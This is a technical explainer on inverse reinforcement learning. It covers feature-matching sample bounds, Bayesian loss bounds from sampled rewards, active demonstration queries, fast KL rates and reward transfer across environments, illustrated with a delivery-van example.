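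With a separate feature for every state-action pair, matching feature totals amounts to matching occupancy measures. With fewer features, the van has less to match, but the guarantee covers fewer rewards. If no feature records traffic lights, the van could match every total and still run red lights. The bound also weakens when the features only approximate the reward. An error of up to 0.01 per step can add 0.02/(1−γ) to regret, which is 2 for γ = 0.99.

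Abbeel and Ng's algorithm matches the totals by repeatedly guessing the reward:

1. Start with any policy and compute its feature totals.
2. Find the weights under which the driver outperforms every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. If this margin is at most ε, stop. Otherwise, compute the best policy for these weights, add it to the list and return to step 2.

When the algorithm stops, some mixture of the listed policies has feature totals within ε of the driver's. The van draws one policy from this mixture at the start of each trip. The ε bound holds even if the weights from step 2 don't resemble the driver's and the driver isn't optimal.

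In a driving simulator, Abbeel and Ng demonstrated five driving styles for two minutes each, including one that hit as many cars as possible. The learned policies broadly reproduced each style. The policy that imitated the car-hitting style collided slightly more often than the demonstrator, with a collision feature of 0.133 instead of 0.117. It spent 32% of its time in the middle lane, compared with the demonstrator's 47%, so it would do noticeably worse if the reward depended only on time spent in that lane.

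### How many demonstrations the match requires

The learner must estimate the driver's feature totals from recordings. Multiplying a total by 1−γ puts it between 0 and 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, an estimate of the scaled total from m independent recordings is off by more than t with probability at most 2e^(−2t²m). The probability that at least one of k such estimates is off by more than t is at most 2ke^(−2t²m).

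Abbeel and Ng measure the gap between the totals by Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of squared gaps. They allow half of ε for estimation error, which leaves each feature an error of only ε/(2√k). Solving for m gives

m ≥ 2k × ln(2k/δ) / (ε²(1−γ)²).

Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, replace the factor 2k with 18 if planning is exact, the features fit the reward and the recordings are long enough. This is possible because regret depends on the largest gap in any one feature, which makes the conversion to Euclidean distance unnecessary. The table shows the number of demonstrations for γ = 0.9, ε = 1 and δ = 0.05.

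| Features | Abbeel and Ng | Syed and Schapire |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 9,200 | 10,400 |
| 64 | 100,000 | 14,100 |
| 640 | 1.3 million | 18,300 |

The newer bound is smaller only with more than nine features. Syed and Schapire believe that the same analysis applies to the older algorithm, so they do not count the smaller bound as an advantage of theirs. They do improve the limit on the number of planning rounds, from k·ln k to ln k. Going from 64 to 640 features multiplies the older limit by about 14 and the newer one by about 1.6.

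The algorithm treats the problem as a game in which an opponent chooses the reward weights and the learner chooses a policy. After each round, the opponent shifts weight towards the features on which the learner does worst relative to the driver. The learner then plans for the new weights, and its final policy is an equal mixture of the policies from all rounds.

The game also allows the van to outperform the driver. Matching feature totals reproduces the driver's faults, including any tailgating. If the learner knows in advance that tailgating is bad and punctuality is good, it can look for a policy that is at least as good as the driver's on every feature and better on some. Without such knowledge, the opponent can reward or penalise any feature, and the learner can guarantee only that it matches the driver.

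These sample sizes are far larger than the methods need in practice. Abbeel and Ng tested their method on a grid of 128 by 128 cells with 64 features and γ = 0.99. Their theorem requires about 100,000 demonstrations to keep regret below a tenth of its maximum, but in the experiment a few were enough to approach the demonstrator's performance. Hoeffding's inequality assumes the worst case, in which features vary as much as possible between demonstrations, and the features in this experiment probably varied much less.

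### What "with probability 95%" refers to

Hoeffding's inequality treats the driver's true reward as fixed and the recordings as random. With δ = 0.05, at most one in 20 sets of recordings leads to a policy that breaks the limit, whatever the true reward. But this does not give the probability of failure for the particular set the learner has. Suppose one set in 25 contains only Sunday trips, and the method fails on all of those sets and no others. The 95% guarantee is still correct, but a learner who sees that all their recordings come from Sundays should expect a policy that breaks the limit.

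A Bayesian guarantee treats the recordings as fixed and the reward as uncertain. It uses all the information in those recordings, but it depends on the prior. Suppose the prior gives a 96% probability that the driver's parcels are sturdy and 4% that they are fragile, and the recordings include no cobbled streets. The recordings give no information about the parcels, so the posterior is the same as the prior. A policy that takes a cobbled short cut then has a 96% posterior probability of causing no loss. If this driver's parcels are fragile, the policy breaks them, and more recordings of the same kind would not change that.

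Posterior probabilities are right on average over many drivers if the drivers' rewards are drawn from the prior and the model of how they act is right. They are not guaranteed to be right for a particular driver. The cautious imitator loses the true model with probability at most α/w, where w is that model's prior weight. This bound holds whichever model on the list is true, rather than only on average over the prior, but it weakens as w falls.

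### Bounding the loss by sampling rewards

Bayesian IRL, which Ramachandran and Amir introduced in 2007, assigns a posterior probability to each possible reward. It needs a model of how the demonstrator chooses actions given a reward, usually Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability of an action is proportional to e^(cQ). Q is the expected total reward if the demonstrator takes that action and acts optimally afterwards, and c measures how reliably the demonstrator picks good actions. If Q is 0.1 higher for one of two available actions, the demonstrator picks that action 73% of the time when c = 10 and 99.3% of the time when c = 50.

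Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the posterior to bound a policy's loss, meaning how far it falls short of the best possible policy rather than the demonstrator. They fix the scale of the reward, since doubling it would double every loss. They then draw many rewards from the posterior, compute the policy's loss under each, and sort the losses.

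The method estimates an upper bound on the loss that holds for 95% of the posterior (α = 0.95). A random sample could miss the highest losses, so the method adds a margin that makes the estimate high enough with 95% confidence (δ = 0.05). In the simplest version, the learner draws N independent rewards and reports the largest loss. This is too low only if all N losses fall below the true 95% point, which has probability 0.95^N. That probability is 0.051 for 58 samples and 0.0485 for 59, so 59 samples are enough.

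More samples allow a less extreme choice. The settings in Brown and Niekum's grid experiments produce 495 samples, for which the 17th largest loss is high enough with 96% confidence. Their formula selects the 18th largest, which lowers the confidence to about 94%. Both confidence levels are calculated for independent samples, but their sampler moves in small steps from one reward to the next, so successive rewards are correlated. They keep only every 20th reward to reduce this correlation.

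The 95% confidence accounts only for the sampler's random error, so running the sampler for longer brings it close to 100% without any new demonstrations. With α = 0.95, the bound leaves out 5% of the posterior, where the loss could be much larger. In the cobbled-street example, this bound would be zero.

### Results on grids and a simulated road

Brown and Niekum tested the method on 200 random 9-by-9 grids with eight types of terrain and γ = 0.9. The table compares their average bound with one derived from Syed and Schapire's theorem, for policies that Abbeel and Ng's algorithm learned.

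| Demonstrations | Bound from sampled rewards | Bound from the older theorem |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 142.6 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 63.8 |
| 9 | 0.13 | 47.5 |

No policy can lose more than 10 in these grids, so all three of the older theorem's bounds are uninformative. Brown and Niekum calculate that 23,146 demonstrations would be needed for the theorem's bound to reach 0.94, which sampling gives after one demonstration. The formula in their appendix gives a bound of about 102 for one demonstration and requires about 11,800 demonstrations to reach 0.94, but the conclusion is the same.

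The bound from sampled rewards was at least as large as the true loss in 98% of cases. This is encouraging, but the test was favourable because the true rewards came from the same distribution that the learner used as its prior, and the demonstrators were optimal. The older theorem assumes much less, since it holds for every weighting of the features and requires no model of the demonstrator's rationality.

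In a simulated driving task, Brown and Niekum gave the learner one 100-step demonstration that avoided collisions and changed lanes at random, then compared three policies. Their baseline was the largest gap in any feature total, which is the worst case over all permitted rewards.

| Policy | Collisions | Worst-case bound | Bound from sampled rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids cars, prefers the right lane | 0 | 5.51 | 0.85 |
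| Stays on the road, ignores cars | 13.65 | 1.93 | 1.09 |
| Stays on the road, tries to hit cars | 42.75 | 4.11 | 2.44 |

The worst-case bound ranks the safe policy last because that policy uses the right lane far more than the demonstrator did, and the bound allows for rewards that depend only on lanes. The posterior gives such rewards little weight because the demonstrator avoided the cars, which someone who cared only about lanes would have had no reason to do.

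The sampled losses can also guide planning. In a small grid, one demonstration showed that red cells were worse than white ones, but not by how much. The policy that was best for the most likely reward crossed some red cells. Brown and Niekum changed this policy one state at a time, always choosing the change that most reduced the bound for α = 0.99. The final policy avoided the red cells.

The main drawback is the computation required, since the sampler has to solve a planning problem for every reward it tries. Bajgar and colleagues avoid this by approximating the posterior over the values of actions, from which the rewards can be computed directly. Their method is the first in Bayesian IRL to train from raw pixels, and they tested it on tasks including two Atari games. Errors in such an approximation would carry over to any loss bound computed from it.

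### When the demonstrator is less rational than the model assumes

The posterior can be badly wrong if c is too high. Brown and Niekum tested this with a demonstrator that took an optimal action 80% of the time and a random one otherwise. With c = 50, the bound often fell below the true loss. With c above 1 and up to 10, the bounds were highly accurate and still tighter than the worst-case bound.

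A high c makes the learner give too much weight to each mistake. Suppose the driver takes a turn that is worse than the alternative by 0.1 under the true reward but better by 0.1 under a wrong one. With c = 50, this one observation favours the wrong reward by a factor of e⁵, or about 148. With c = 10, the factor is about 2.7. If c is too high, a few random mistakes can therefore convince the learner that the driver made them on purpose, and the bound shrinks as the learner becomes more certain of the wrong reward.

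No value of c describes this demonstrator exactly, because it takes random actions regardless of how much reward they lose, whereas a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator makes large mistakes less often than small ones. Brown and Niekum leave the choice of c to future work. Someone who sets it too high can't tell from the bound itself.

### Choosing which demonstrations to request

If the driver's time is scarce, the learner can ask for demonstrations where they would help most. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025) give a method for this in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. PAC, or "probably approximately correct", here means that, under the posterior, the policy's loss is at most ε with probability at least 1−δ. The method assumes the learner knows the demonstrator's rationality coefficient c.

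At each step, the learner asks for a demonstration from the starting state that should reveal most about whether its current actions are right. Asking where the driver's next action is hardest to predict can fail. If the van is stuck in a yard where every action has the same effect, the driver chooses completely at random. In a test, an earlier method that used this rule kept asking about such a state and learned nothing useful.

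The proof that the new method succeeds has three steps:

1. If no policy meets the target, then in some state the learner's action has probability at least δ/|S| of being worse than the best action by at least (1−γ)ε, where |S| is the number of states.
2. The learner always chooses the action most likely to be optimal, so there is also a fair chance that its action is right. The demonstrator would act differently in the two cases, and the researchers prove a lower limit on the TV distance between its action distributions. By Pinsker's inequality, each answer then provides at least some minimum amount of information on average.
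3. The learner's initial uncertainty is finite, so it can gain that minimum only a limited number of times.

The resulting limit is extremely loose. With 100 states, four actions, γ = 0.9, c = 4 and ε = δ = 0.1, the guaranteed TV distance is only about 0.0016, and the theorem allows about 1.5 trillion queries. In experiments on random grids with 100 states, a version of the method that gives more weight to frequently visited states met the target within 50 queries. An earlier method based on Brown and Niekum's loss bound did about as well on another set of grids, but it has no such guarantee.

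### A faster rate for whole runs

The theorems about feature totals limit regret, but two policies with the same totals can produce very different runs. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) bounds the KL divergence between the demonstrator's distribution over whole runs and the imitator's. The imitator infers a reward, then follows the policy that maximises this reward plus a bonus for randomness, whose size is set by a temperature. With this bonus, each reward has exactly one optimal policy, which gives every action a positive probability. The demonstrator need not be optimal for any reward, but the runs must have a fixed number of steps.

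They compare two ways to choose the reward:

- Maximum likelihood picks the reward whose optimal policy gives the recorded actions the highest probability.
- Min-max IRL picks the reward under which the recorded runs fall least short of the best achievable score.

Min-max IRL and maximum likelihood choose the same policy if the data is unlimited or the environment is deterministic. With finite data and chance events, they can choose different policies. Suppose the driver's bridge is clear on 75% of days in the long run but was clear on nine of the ten recorded days. Min-max IRL fits its policy to the recorded 90%, so it attributes some of the driver's good luck to a preference for smooth crossings. Maximum likelihood fits only what the driver chose in each situation.

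Maximum likelihood therefore uses the data better in random environments, but its optimisation problem can have many local optima. The min-max IRL problem is always convex, so it is much easier to solve. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour leave open whether any method can be both efficient to compute and statistically optimal in random environments.

Behavioural cloning with log loss also fits this framework. Each candidate policy is optimal for a reward equal to the temperature times the logarithm of the probability it gives each action. Min-max IRL over all such rewards chooses the same policy as cloning, provided no candidate gives any action a probability too close to zero.

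For rewards that are linear in d features, the main theorem covers min-max IRL. In a deterministic environment, if some permitted reward explains the demonstrator exactly and n is large enough, the KL divergence between whole runs is at most of order

d × ln(1/δ) / n,

with probability at least 1−δ over the recordings. Earlier guarantees for IRL shrank only like 1/√n. Classical statistics gives the constant for large n, with an average divergence of about d/(2n). For eight features and 1,000 demonstrations, that is 0.004, so by Pinsker's inequality the average TV distance between whole runs is at most about 0.045. With 10,000 demonstrations the limit is 0.014, so the limit on TV still shrinks only like 1/√n.

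The length of the run does not appear in this rate, but it can affect how many demonstrations are needed before the rate applies. That number also rises if the temperature is low or if some combination of features has little influence on behaviour. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that no learner can estimate the reward weights at a rate faster than 1/n, even if it already knows them approximately.

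If no permitted reward explains the demonstrator, some divergence between the learner and the demonstrator remains however much data the learner has. For example, suppose the demonstrator is a driver who always turns right, but every policy the learner considers sometimes turns left. If the closest policy turns right with probability 0.99 at each crossroads, the total variation distance between its trajectory distribution and the driver's is 0.63 over 100 crossroads.

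Foster and colleagues show that cloning achieves the same 1/n rate, in squared Hellinger distance, when the policy itself has a simple form with d parameters. IRL therefore has the advantage when the reward is simpler than the policy, as in Li and colleagues' bounds. For example, a delivery driver who cares only about speed and safety might make thousands of different choices across a town, all of which follow from a map and a few weights on those goals.

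### Using the reward in a new environment

The ambiguity of the reward matters again if the environment changes. Suppose two rewards fit the old recordings perfectly, one for reaching the customer at the first crossroads and one for turning right there. If the town then introduces a one-way system that makes turning left the only way to reach the customer, a van that learned the first reward adapts, while a van that learned the second goes the wrong way.

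Demonstrations in several environments can resolve this. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026), the learner chooses where to request each demonstration from a fixed set of environments. It first requests demonstrations in each environment in turn, then picks the one that should reveal most about the parts of the reward it knows least. After the initial phase, the loss in every environment in the set shrinks like 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations, and the rate does not depend on the number of environments. The guarantee holds for a fixed true reward, with the probability taken over the demonstrations.

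A further loss can remain in a new environment outside the set, due to parts of the reward that none of the available environments reveal. More demonstrations in those environments cannot remove it. The theory also assumes that the demonstrator maximises its reward plus a bonus for randomness, weighted by a temperature that the learner knows. Assuming the wrong temperature adds an error that depends on how far the demonstrator is from optimal under that temperature.

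Villin and colleagues tested the method on sets of 100 random mazes. When the learner chose the most informative maze from the start, it did as well with 20 demonstrations as it did with 100 when it tried the mazes in turn. The theorem requires an initial phase, and the version that included it took about 60 demonstrations to catch up. The learner often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. The demonstrator then wandered at random, which showed that it had no preference among the places it could reach.
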